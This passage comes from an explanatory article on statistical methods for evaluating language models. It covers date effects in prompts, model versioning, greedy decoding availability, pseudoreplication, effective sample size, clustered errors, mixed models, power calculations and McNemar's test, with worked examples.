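These gaps are between the dates with the highest and lowest accuracy in a year, so two ordinary days would differ much less. For Llama 3.1 8B on the multiple-choice test MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.78% of the mean across dates, 0.61% across batch sizes, 0.52% across levels of numerical precision and 0.48% across GPU types. The paper concludes that dates matter more than these other sources, but this direct comparison covers only one model on one test, and the difference between dates and batch sizes is small.

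Six different wordings of the system instruction also produced 0.78%. The date seems to act like any other small change of wording, and no date was reliably better. Two models' scores on the same test were both above or both below their yearly averages on only 51% of dates. Still, changing the date from 26 to 27 June 2024 was enough to swap the top two models on MMLU.

A second run on the next day may not be a true repeat, because a new date in the template changes the complete prompt. GPT-5.1's scores matched when tests were repeated on the same day, but its scores on the science test GPQA varied by up to 4 points from day to day. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template, or fixing it and reporting it. Users of a hosted model cannot do this if the provider adds the date on its own server, but they can run both conditions of an experiment on the same day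 so that they don't mistake an effect of the date for an effect of the prompt.

Providers can also replace the model behind a name. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was current, Anthropic's documentation said that names ending in "-latest" move to the newest version, typically within a week of its release, and recommended using specific versions for consistent behaviour. OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026 records that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to "gpt-5.6-sol". A name without a date can still refer to a fixed version, as "claude-opus-5" does according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

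A host could also change a model's answers by compressing it to save money while keeping the same name. When Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1 8B with its parameters stored in 4 bits, 12.6% of scores flipped and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. With an 8-bit version, 8.7% of scores flipped, with no detectable loss of accuracy. They recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the items that flipped, to tell a real loss from noise.

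Providers eventually withdraw model versions. OpenAI's planned shutdown date for the GPT-5.1 version that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested is 1 April 2027. After that, nobody will be able to repeat that part of their study through OpenAI's service. If researchers save every prompt and reply, others can still rescore the original outputs.

### Where greedy decoding is still available

Anthropic has rejected non-default temperatures on its Opus models since Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, and the *Migration guide* confirms that this applies to Claude Opus 5. Current versions of Anthropic's Python library do not define the setting. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit temperature for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, and they cannot switch off that model's reasoning.

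OpenAI's restrictions on sampling settings vary by model. Its API reference, *Create chat completion*, warns that support for settings can differ, "particularly for newer reasoning models". In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano posted an error stating that the model supports only the default value of 1. Another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, includes a table that a user checked against the API. In that table, reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept a temperature when their reasoning effort is "none". According to EvoLink, a company that resells access to models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support that effort level, so greedy decoding is not available on them this way.

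OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many providers, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5, according to its guides to Claude 4.7 and Claude 5 Sonnet. An old script that sets the temperature to zero will run there without an error message and collect replies at the default setting. An error message would be better for the researcher, because she would notice the problem.

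As of late 2026, greedy decoding is mainly available for open-weight models and some older or smaller hosted ones. On the leading commercial models, repeated runs differ because of random sampling as well as rounding, so a single run per item is noisier than a greedy run would be.

### Measuring the variation

Three to five runs of the full test, spread over a day so that the server's load varies, are enough to show whether an experiment's score moves by a tenth of a point or by several points. The report should give the exact model version, the dates, the standard deviation of the score across runs and the share of items whose score changed. Repeating only the items that looked wrong would bias the result upward, since only those answers would get another chance to change.

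Suppose, with invented numbers, that the geography researcher runs her plain condition five times and gets 70, 71, 70, 69 and 70 correct answers out of 100. The standard deviation across runs is 0.7 points. She calculated her standard error of 4.6 points from the scores of a single run, which already contain that run's noise, so she should not add the run-to-run variation again. Averaging the five runs removes most of the run-to-run variance but lowers the standard error only from 4.58 to 4.54 points.

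The 0.7 points are measurement error, meaning uncertainty about how this model scores on these exact prompts. She should report them as such, separately from the standard error. Readers can use them to judge how closely another laboratory could expect to reproduce the 70 with the same prompts, model and set-up. A hundred more runs would estimate that figure more precisely but would provide no evidence about how the model handles other geography questions or rewordings of the same ones.

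## What counts as one observation

The geography researcher's full design produces 6,000 replies to 1,200 prompts built from 100 questions. Her sample size depends on what she wants to conclude. It is 100 for a conclusion about geography questions, because she chose the 100 questions independently, and 3 for a conclusion about wordings, because she used 3 templates. If the model is deterministic, the sample size is not 6,000 for any conclusion she might draw.

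*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) separates the unit of observation, a single reply, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently. The experimental unit is the model in a comparison of models and the wording in a study of wordings. If a researcher asks many questions in one conversation, the experimental unit may be the whole conversation, because the model's earlier replies are part of its input for the next one. Pseudoreplication means counting outputs as independent observations when they are copies of one another or depend on one another.

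### The cost of counting copies

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher wants to know how often a model flatters its users. She writes 20 prompts, runs each one 50 times at temperature zero, and finds flattery in 500 of the 1,000 replies. If she treats the replies as independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} = 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. But if the 50 runs of each prompt are identical, she has only 20 different results, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/20} = 0.112$, or 11.2 points. Her 95% interval should run from 28% to 72%, not from 47% to 53%.

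The narrow interval usually misses the true rate. Suppose the model flatters on exactly half of all prompts of this kind. With 20 prompts, the observed rate is always a multiple of 5%, so an interval of ±3 points contains the true 50% only if exactly 10 prompts produce flattery. That happens 18% of the time, so an interval labelled 95% misses the true rate in 82% of such experiments. Running each prompt 5,000 times would narrow the interval further without bringing the estimate closer to the true rate.

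The same mistake can occur in paired comparisons. In the geography experiment, the extra sentence improved 14 answers and made 6 worse, which gave a p-value of 0.12. Fifty identical runs would produce 700 improved answers and 300 worse ones. A test that treated all 1,000 as separate observations would give a p-value below $10^{-30}$, even though they came from the same 20 questions.

### Effective sample size

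Repeat runs of a prompt are often correlated without being identical. The within-prompt correlation $r$, also called the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. It is 1 if every run of a prompt gives the same result, and 0 if one reply to a prompt doesn't help predict the next reply to it.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single score. Each of a prompt's $k$ runs is correlated with the $k-1$ others, so the prompt's average has variance $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)r)/k$. Averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides this by $n$. A sample of $N$ independent outputs would have variance $\sigma^2/N$, and setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

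$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With 20 prompts, 50 runs of each and $r = 0.95$, the effective sample size is $1000/47.55$, or about 21, so the 980 replies after the first run of each prompt add about as much information as one more prompt would.

| Within-prompt correlation | Effective sample size | Standard error at a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 0.05 | 290 | 2.9 points |
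| 0.25 | 75 | 5.8 points |
| 0.5 | 39 | 8.0 points |
| 0.95 | 21 | 10.9 points |
| 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |

Even a correlation of 0.05 removes more than two thirds of the apparent sample. More runs cannot make up for this, because the effective sample size never exceeds $n/r$, however large $k$ becomes. In Miller's evenly spread true/false test at temperature 1, for example, the item variance is 1/12 and the total variance is 1/4, so $r$ is 1/3 and 20 questions give an effective sample size of at most 60. Under greedy decoding, $r$ is 1, apart from any residual run-to-run variance, so the effective sample size is 20.

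### Nouns, verbs and prompts

Psychologists faced a related problem when they gave the same list of words to many people. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and the psychologist Herbert Clark took up in 1973. Two experimenters study a task, such as spelling, on which people do equally well with nouns and verbs. One expects nouns to be easier. She picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds a significant advantage for nouns. The other expects the opposite, picks different words, and finds a significant advantage for verbs.

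Each result is correct for the words used, since the first experimenter's nouns happened to be easier than her verbs, but it is a mistake to extend either result to all nouns and verbs. Testing more people would make both experimenters more confident but would not reduce their disagreement. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The analysis assumes that a fixed effect is constant across the population in question, while a random effect varies. Treating words as a random effect means treating those in the experiment as a sample of the words that could have been used.

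Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that false positive rates could reach at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. Later critics thought psychologists had become too strict. According to Schuurman (2011), Raaijmakers and colleagues argued in 1999 that matching or counterbalancing the words across conditions greatly reduces the bias. A paired comparison has the same advantage, because a hard question is hard in both conditions. But pairing doesn't remove variation in how much the new condition helps on each question, and it is impossible when the conditions are themselves kinds of question, just as an experiment comparing nouns with verbs can't use the same words in both conditions.

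In language model experiments, repeat runs take the place of participants. In another invented example, a researcher thinks a model answers questions about rivers better than questions about mountains. He writes ten questions on each topic and runs every question 50 times with greedy decoding. The model answers seven river questions and five mountain questions correctly, and its answers are the same on every run, so he counts 350 correct out of 500 for rivers and 250 out of 500 for mountains. His p-value is about one in ten billion. A colleague with the opposite theory does the same with 20 other questions. The model gets five river questions and seven mountain questions right, which gives her the same p-value. An exact test that counts each question once gives $p = 0.65$ for either researcher.

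### The GPT-4 counting study

Ball and colleagues showed that the fallacy applies to the wording of a prompt as well as to its subject. They gave GPT-4 lists made up of the words "mango" and "peach" and asked how many times "mango" appeared. One wording put the question before the list, and the other put it after. They ran 500 trials with each wording and drew a new list for every trial.

| List length | Question first | List first |
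|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% |

At length 20, accuracy was 48.2%, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of ±4.4 points. But moving the question raised accuracy by 28 points. Changing the words to "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%, and making "mango" appear with a probability of 70% instead of 50% lowered it to 30.8%.

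Each of the 500 trials used a different list, so none was a copy of another. The trials are a good sample of lists of this kind, but each column tests only one wording. The ±4.4-point margin therefore covers only the choice of lists. Ball and colleagues call such a margin a lower bound and say they could not rule out a true margin of ±30 points. Putting the list first also may not always help. On GPT-3.5, that wording scored 33.0% against 17.8% at length 20, but 55.6% against 61.8% at length 15, though the second gap could be chance.

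These percentages are only of historical interest, because GPT-4 is long out of date. The researchers also sampled at a non-zero temperature (the paper gives 0.7 in one sentence and 0.9 in another), but random token choices would largely average out over 500 trials, so they cannot explain a gap of 28 points. Greedy decoding might have changed the size of the gap, but a new wording still changes the logits, and so can change which token ranks first.

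The mathematics of generalising from a sample of inputs is also the same without random decoding. Kübler and colleagues define accuracy by treating the model as a deterministic function and the inputs as random draws, and note that any randomness in decoding can count as part of the input. If anything, greedy decoding makes pseudoreplication easier to commit. If the researchers had run one list 500 times at temperature zero, they would have measured an accuracy of 0% or 100%, with a standard error of zero.

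### Clustered standard errors

The simplest way to handle repeated runs is to average each prompt's scores and calculate the standard error from the averages. In the flattery example, this gives 20 averages and a standard error of 11.2 points. Miller recommends this method and warns that a standard error pooled over all the answers would be wrong because answers to the same question are not independent.

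Dependence can also come from the questions themselves. A reading test may ask 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get many of them wrong. Clustered standard errors allow for this. The researcher puts related scores into the same cluster, and adds a correction to the square of the ordinary standard error:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i d_j$$

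Here $N$ is the total number of scores, and $d_i$ is score $i$ minus the mean of all the scores. For every pair of scores in the same cluster, the formula multiplies their differences from the mean. The product is positive if both scores are above the mean or both are below it, so similar scores within a cluster increase the standard error. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products tend to cancel out. When each flattery prompt is treated as a cluster of 50 identical scores, the formula again gives 11.2 points.

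Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests. MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in ten languages, and the other two are reading tests. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio, a rough effective sample size.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
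| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

The clustered standard error is three times the ordinary one on DROP, but clustering makes little difference on RACE-H. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that calculates clustered errors for evaluations, attributes the threefold figure to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller measured it on groups of related questions. Repeated sampling can produce a larger ratio, which is $\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ identical runs, or about seven for 50 runs.

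Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are fewer than roughly 20 clusters, and Lin recommends bias-corrected versions as a check. With fewer than about five clusters, he would treat the results as a description of the cases tested. He also asks authors to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation, so that readers can judge how much independent evidence there is.

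### Random effects for items and templates

In the geography experiment every question appears in every template. Two scores can therefore be related because they share a question or because they share a template, and clustering by question alone would miss the second connection. A mixed model handles both. It combines fixed effects, such as the effect of the extra sentence, with random effects for the things that the researcher sampled. For item $i$ in template $t$ under condition $c$ (0 without the extra sentence, 1 with it), the model is

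$$s_{itc} = \mu + \beta c + a_i + b_t + e_{itc}$$

The researcher wants to know $\beta$, the average effect of the sentence. The term $a_i$ raises or lowers all the scores of one item, $b_t$ does the same for one template, and $e_{itc}$ is what remains. The software estimates the variance of each of these three terms. In the R package lme4, which Lin uses for a similar model with conversations in place of templates, the formula would be `score ~ condition + (1 | item) + (1 | template)`. Right-or-wrong scores usually need a logistic version.

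This model assumes that the sentence helps every item and template equally. If it might help in one template and hurt in another, the researcher should let $\beta$ vary as well, by writing `(1 + condition | template)` and the same for items. Without these random slopes, she can commit a form of Clark's fallacy by treating the effect seen in three templates as the effect in all templates. But three templates are hardly enough to estimate how much the effect varies, so she would do better to report the three results separately.

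Repeated runs are useful in a mixed model when decoding is random. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a researcher who takes one sampled output per prompt cannot separate the prompt's effect from sampling variation, and may exaggerate that effect. The study samples each prompt repeatedly and uses a mixed model to separate the two. Greedy decoding has no sampling variation, so the researcher should delete the duplicate rows. Otherwise, a mixed model with random effects for items and templates will count 50 identical rows as 50 pieces of evidence about $\beta$.

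### A study with three repeats of every run

Large datasets with identical repeats still appear. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether language models, like people, rate a claim as truer after seeing it several times. A model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts each, with one claim in every feed. It then rated that claim and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The researchers used 100 statements with ten sets of feeds for each, and ran everything three times to see whether the answers changed.

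Their preliminary analysis covered 287,996 ratings from three open models, at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. The standard deviation between replications was 0.00008 points, compared with 1.11 between statements and 1.00 between sets of feeds. They concluded that the ratings were practically identical across replications, even at the higher temperature. The small standard deviation between replications is limited evidence for this, because it measures whether all the ratings in one replication were higher or lower together. It would also be near zero if each rating varied independently. Comparing the three ratings of each claim would show whether individual ratings varied.

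If the replications were exact copies, the 287,996 ratings contain only about 96,000 distinct ones. The main analysis added GPT-5-nano and dropped the replication level from the model, but apparently kept all three sets of ratings. If so, copying would make its standard errors too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.7. The largest effects would still be far above the usual significance threshold after correction. Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings by 0.98 points, which is 35 times the reported standard error and would be about 20 times the corrected one. For Llama the rise was only 0.10 points, and the ratio would fall from 3.5 to 2.0, close to the threshold.

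Bouleimen and colleagues also ran simpler regressions that avoid the problem by averaging each statement's ratings first, which left 100 data points. For a statement that Llama would otherwise rate as neutral, the estimated rise at temperature 0.1 was 0.27 points, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.50. This is a slightly different quantity from the average rise, but the width of the interval gives a better idea of how much we can learn about Llama from 100 statements.

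Varying the feeds was more informative than repeating them would have been. Differences between statements accounted for 24.3% of the variance in the main analysis, and differences between feeds accounted for 25.3%. If the researchers had run a single set of feeds 30 times for each statement, they could not have separated these two sources of variance.

### Repeated outputs as simulated participants

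Some researchers would defend counting every output as an observation, on the grounds that 1,000 replies from a model are like the answers a psychologist gets by asking 1,000 people the same question. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) calls randomness "a feature, not a bug" of language models, and suggests that scientists collect samples from them as they do from people and run statistics on the samples.

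In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review first posted in 2025, Lin (2027) accepts part of this. Replies to the same prompt in fresh conversations may be independent draws from the model's output distribution. But they all come from the same parameters and training, so they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. One of his examples is a study that treats 1,000 completions at temperature 1.0 as 1,000 participants and gets confidence intervals that are too narrow.

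Independent trials can share a distribution, as tosses of one coin do. Lin's version is therefore more accurate than *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), which says that replies to one prompt are not independent trials, even at high temperatures, because they all sample the same distribution. A thousand sampled replies can show how often this model gives a certain answer to this prompt, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. They cannot show how it would answer other prompts or how much people differ.

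Under greedy decoding, 1,000 simulated participants who receive the same prompt will all give the same answer, so they count as one observation. A researcher can get different answers by describing a different person in each prompt. The sample size is then the number of descriptions, so running 200 descriptions five times each still gives 200 observations. The simulated people may still make the same mistakes, however. Lin cites an experiment by Aher and colleagues in which simulated participants reproduced the results of several classic studies but not the wisdom of crowds, where averaging many guesses gives a better answer because people's errors are independent.

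Simulated participants also tend to vary less than real ones, which makes small samples look sufficient. Lin describes work by Bisbee and colleagues in which a standard power formula, given the variance of model replies, greatly underestimated the number of observations needed. He advises researchers to plan their sample size by counting independent units, such as distinct prompts, and to estimate the variance from a pilot study on the same model.

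## How many test items a comparison needs

A comparison of two models or prompts needs enough items to detect the smallest difference of interest despite the variance across items. Halving that difference quadruples the number of items needed, so a test that can distinguish a good model from a bad one may be far too small to compare two good models with similar scores.

### Miller's sample-size formula

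A researcher who reports an effect only when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction keeps her false positive rate at 5%. For 80% power, the measured effect must pass that threshold in 80% of experiments. Measured effects follow a bell curve centred on the true effect, so 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The minimum detectable effect $\delta$ is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

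In a paired comparison, the standard error is $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $V$ is the variance across items of the difference between the two scores. Solving for the number of items $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

Miller splits $V$ into three parts:

$$V = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the difference between the models' expected scores, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their run-to-run variances, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs per item. Under greedy decoding, both run-to-run variances are zero.

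In Miller's example, the scores are token probabilities, so they have no run-to-run variance either. He sets $\omega^2$ to 1/9 and wants to detect a difference of 3 points, which takes $7.85 \times (1/9)/0.03^2$, or about 969 questions. He concludes that new tests should contain at least 1,000.

Miller's example contains a small error. Miller assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference is then $1/12 + 1/12 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 1/12 = 1/12$, not 1/9, so 727 questions are enough. A correlation of 1/3 would give a variance of 1/9 and require 969 questions.

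Pairing reduces the number of questions needed if both models find the same questions hard, because the shared difficulty cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. If each model answered a separate set of questions, nothing would cancel, and each set would need about 1,450 questions.

### Greedy right-or-wrong scores

When scores are right or wrong, each item's difference is +1, −1 or 0. Its square is 1 if the two scores differ and 0 if they agree, so the average square is the flip probability $p$, and the variance is $p - \delta^2$. For small effects the second term hardly matters. With 10% flips and a 3-point effect, it lowers the variance only from 0.1 to 0.0991. The formula becomes

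$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,p}{\delta^2}$$

The table gives the number of items for a 5% two-sided error rate and 80% power.

| Flip probability | To detect 5 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 870 | 1,960 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 630 | 1,740 | 3,920 | 15,700 |
| 30% | 940 | 2,620 | 5,890 | 23,500 |

The geography researcher, whose flip probability is 20%, would need about 630 questions to detect a 5-point gain from "Check your answer before replying", but she wrote 100. If she ignored the pairing and treated two scores near 70% as independent, the variance would be 0.42 instead of 0.20, and she would need about 1,320 questions.

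Greedy decoding also increases the number of questions needed in Miller's example, because it triples each model's variance from 1/12 to 1/4. If the correlation between the two models stays at 0.5, the variance of the difference is 1/4, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,180 questions.

A pilot study can give a rough estimate of the flip probability. If 5 of 50 pilot items flip, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points could then take anywhere from fewer than 400 items to almost 1,900, and a cautious researcher would plan for the higher figure.

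### McNemar's exact test

Once the replies are in, McNemar's test uses only the items on which the two conditions disagree. If neither condition is better, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. For $m$ disagreements, of which the larger group contains $b$, the exact two-sided p-value is the probability that $m$ fair coins split at least that unevenly:

$$p_{\text{value}} = 2\sum_{j=b}^{m}\binom{m}{j}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

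The coin-toss calculation for the geography experiment, which had 14 improvements and 6 losses, was an exact McNemar test. In this test, an even split between improvements and losses gives a p-value of 1.

With five disagreements, the most extreme result is that all five favour the same condition, which gives a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$. Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least six disagreements, and if all six favour the same condition, the p-value is 0.031.

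| Disagreements | Least uneven split with p below 0.05 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 0.035 |

This limit makes some experiments too small to be worth running. A test of 30 items with a 10% flip probability has a 93% chance of producing five or fewer disagreements, which is too few for a significant result even if they all go in the same direction.

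Because items on which the two models agree don't affect the test, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro and found that it got 5,604 of them right every time or wrong every time. Dropping those questions, nearly half the set, kept 86% of the flips between the original model and a 4-bit version. This saves computing time but doesn't increase the power of the original test. The shortened set also no longer measures ordinary accuracy, because the easiest and hardest questions are gone.

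### Detecting a drop of 0.3 points

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided McNemar test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it worse. The test counts only evidence of a decline, so its p-value is half the two-sided one. A one-sided test is reasonable when an improvement would lead to the same decision as no change. A researcher who would report an effect in either direction needs the two-sided test.

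With the flips from all benchmarks pooled, the smallest significant drop was in Llama-3.3 70B with part of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. Its accuracy on 20,282 questions fell by 0.29 points. About 850 scores (4.18%) flipped, and flips from right to wrong outnumbered flips from wrong to right by about 60. The one-sided p-value was 0.025, so a two-sided test would just miss significance at 0.05.

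The result shows that large paired tests can detect very small declines, though not reliably. By the power formula, this test would detect a true drop of 0.3 points about two-thirds of the time. Another compressed version, tested on the same questions and with the same flip probability, showed much stronger evidence of a decline, with a 0.61-point drop and a p-value of about 1 in 75,000.

A paired comparison is most sensitive when the two models are closely related. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when accuracy is near 50% and 10% of items flip between correct and incorrect from one model to the other, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. Unrelated models disagree on more items, so pairing reduces the standard error less.

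### How noisy real benchmarks are

Wang measured the disagreement between all pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, for two models of similar accuracy $a$ that each answer every question once, the variance of the paired difference is about $a(1-a)$. This is also the variance of a single model's per-question score, so the standard error of the accuracy gap is about the same as that of either model's accuracy.

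The rule provides a first guess at the flip probability. Two models near 70% accuracy should disagree on about 21% of items, and two models near 90% on about 9%. Most of Wang's measurements used sampled answers, but lowering the temperature hardly changed the total noise on one coding benchmark, so the rule is a reasonable starting point for greedy decoding too. It works less well on multiple-choice tests where models score close to chance.

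The gap needed for significance still varies a good deal from one pair of models to another. *Eval-Arena*, which compares thousands of pairs, lists the smallest gap that reached significance and the largest that did not.

| Benchmark | Items | Smallest significant gap | Largest non-significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 164 | 4.9 points | 9.8 points |
| MBPP (code) | 378 | 3.7 points | 5.8 points |
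| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 1.5 points | 2.6 points |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 10,042 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |

On HumanEval, a lead of eight questions was significant for one pair, but a lead of sixteen was not significant for another, because the pairs differed in how many questions they disagreed on. Readers can't tell from two accuracies alone whether a lead is significant, so authors should also publish the flip probability or the score on each item.

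### Noise that greedy decoding cannot average away

Wang also split the paired noise into noise from sampling questions (data noise) and noise from sampling answers (prediction noise). At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise was usually larger. Models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard, so most of the data noise cancels in a paired comparison, but the noise from their random token choices does not. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data noise was typically less than half the prediction noise.

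Researchers who sample can average away the prediction noise. Wang calculates the standard errors for two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval. Multiplying these standard errors by 2.80 gives the minimum detectable effects.

| Comparison on 164 items | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p below 0.05 | Minimum detectable effect, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 12 points | 17 points |
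| Paired, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–6 points |

The last two columns differ because, when the true effect equals the significance threshold, the measured effect has an even chance of falling below it.

The gain from averaging can be much larger when the models are closely related. On the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Wang reports a paired standard error of 1.9 points, of which data noise contributes only 0.22.

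A researcher who decodes greedily cannot make a comparison more precise by sampling each question repeatedly, because every run gives the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A answers a true/false question correctly with probability 0.52 and model B with probability 0.48. Averaged over many samples, their scores on the question differ by about 0.04. Under greedy decoding, each model always gives its more probable answer, so A scores 1, B scores 0, and the difference becomes 1.

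The researcher therefore needs more test items to gain precision. Reducing the standard error from 4 points to between 1 and 2 points takes 4 to 16 times as many items. For HumanEval, which has 164 questions, that means roughly 650 to 2,600. If she can change the method, scoring token probabilities or averaging sampled answers usually takes less effort than writing that many new questions. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one to ten sampled answers per question lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to about 7.5. A greedy comparison with 25% flips would stay at 10 points.

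More precision is not always useful, though. Wang imagines one model with a 60% chance of answering each true/false question correctly and another with a 61% chance. Enough samples would establish the difference, but both models would get every question right under either majority voting or greedy decoding. A researcher who cares only about greedy answers would be correct to call them equal.

### Why small experiments exaggerate

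Low power makes researchers miss real effects and, on average, overestimate the ones they find. Suppose the extra sentence in the geography experiment truly adds 5 points. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so a measured gain is significant only if it is about 9 points or more. Every significant gain is therefore larger than the true gain, and the average one is about 11 points. With 630 questions, the threshold falls to 3.5 points and the average significant gain to 5.6.

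If the true gain is 1 point, the 100-question experiment reaches significance about 6% of the time. These significant results exaggerate the gain about tenfold, and about a quarter of them have the wrong sign. A researcher who publishes only her significant findings would report a large effect that other laboratories fail to reproduce, even if she ran each experiment correctly.

Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be real. *Bad Smells in Software Analytics Papers* (2018) gives the formula for the probability that a significant finding reflects a true effect:

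$$\frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R+\alpha}$$

Here $1-\beta$ is the power, $\alpha$ is the significance threshold and $R$ is the odds, before the study, that the effect exists. If one prompt trick in five works, $R$ is 1/4. With $\alpha = 0.05$, 80% of significant findings are real at 80% power, but only half are real at 20% power.

Before large language models dominated the field, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) analysed existing papers and datasets in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* and found that underpowered experiments were common in language research. Several tasks in GLUE, then a popular set of language tests, had so few items that most attempts to beat the best model lacked adequate power. Power was higher in machine translation, where a typical test of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, a standard measure of translation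 quality. The researchers warn that in small samples, significant improvements "will exaggerate or reverse the true effect".

### Reasoning gains on 30-question contests

Test sets later became even smaller in research on reasoning. In early 2025, many groups trained small models to reason and tested them on AIME, an American school mathematics contest with two papers a year. The two papers contain 30 questions in total, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. With a 20% flip probability, a greedy comparison on 30 questions has a minimum detectable effect of about 23 percentage points, or seven questions.

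*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested the models with the same software and hardware, and averaged scores over ten random seeds on each small contest, to see which of the reported gains would hold up. Several of the models were trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

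| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for any of the three. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points in 2024 but only 4.7 in 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting to the older questions.

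In their results, reinforcement learning produced significant gains when applied to base models that had not already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and fine-tuning on worked solutions helped consistently. The results therefore do not show that reinforcement learning fails in general. The claims that failed rested largely on a handful of questions in small contests.

They put the standard deviation across seeds at 5 to 15 points. The 15 looks more like a range than a standard deviation, since a score on 30 independently sampled answers has a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points, and for the models in the table above it is between 3.7 and 7.7. That is still enough to create or hide most of the gains. However, Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent sampling predicts, especially for agents.

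Averaging over seeds helps, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) compared AIME contests from 1983 to 2025 and found that most models did substantially worse in some years, including 1994 and 2025. Running ten seeds on one year's contest improves the estimate for that year only.

Averaging eight runs also does not give a stable score on so few questions. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B averaged between 20.4% and 27.1% on the HMMT 2025 contest, depending on which seed started the eight runs. Its average over four contests ranged only from 34.0% to 35.3%.

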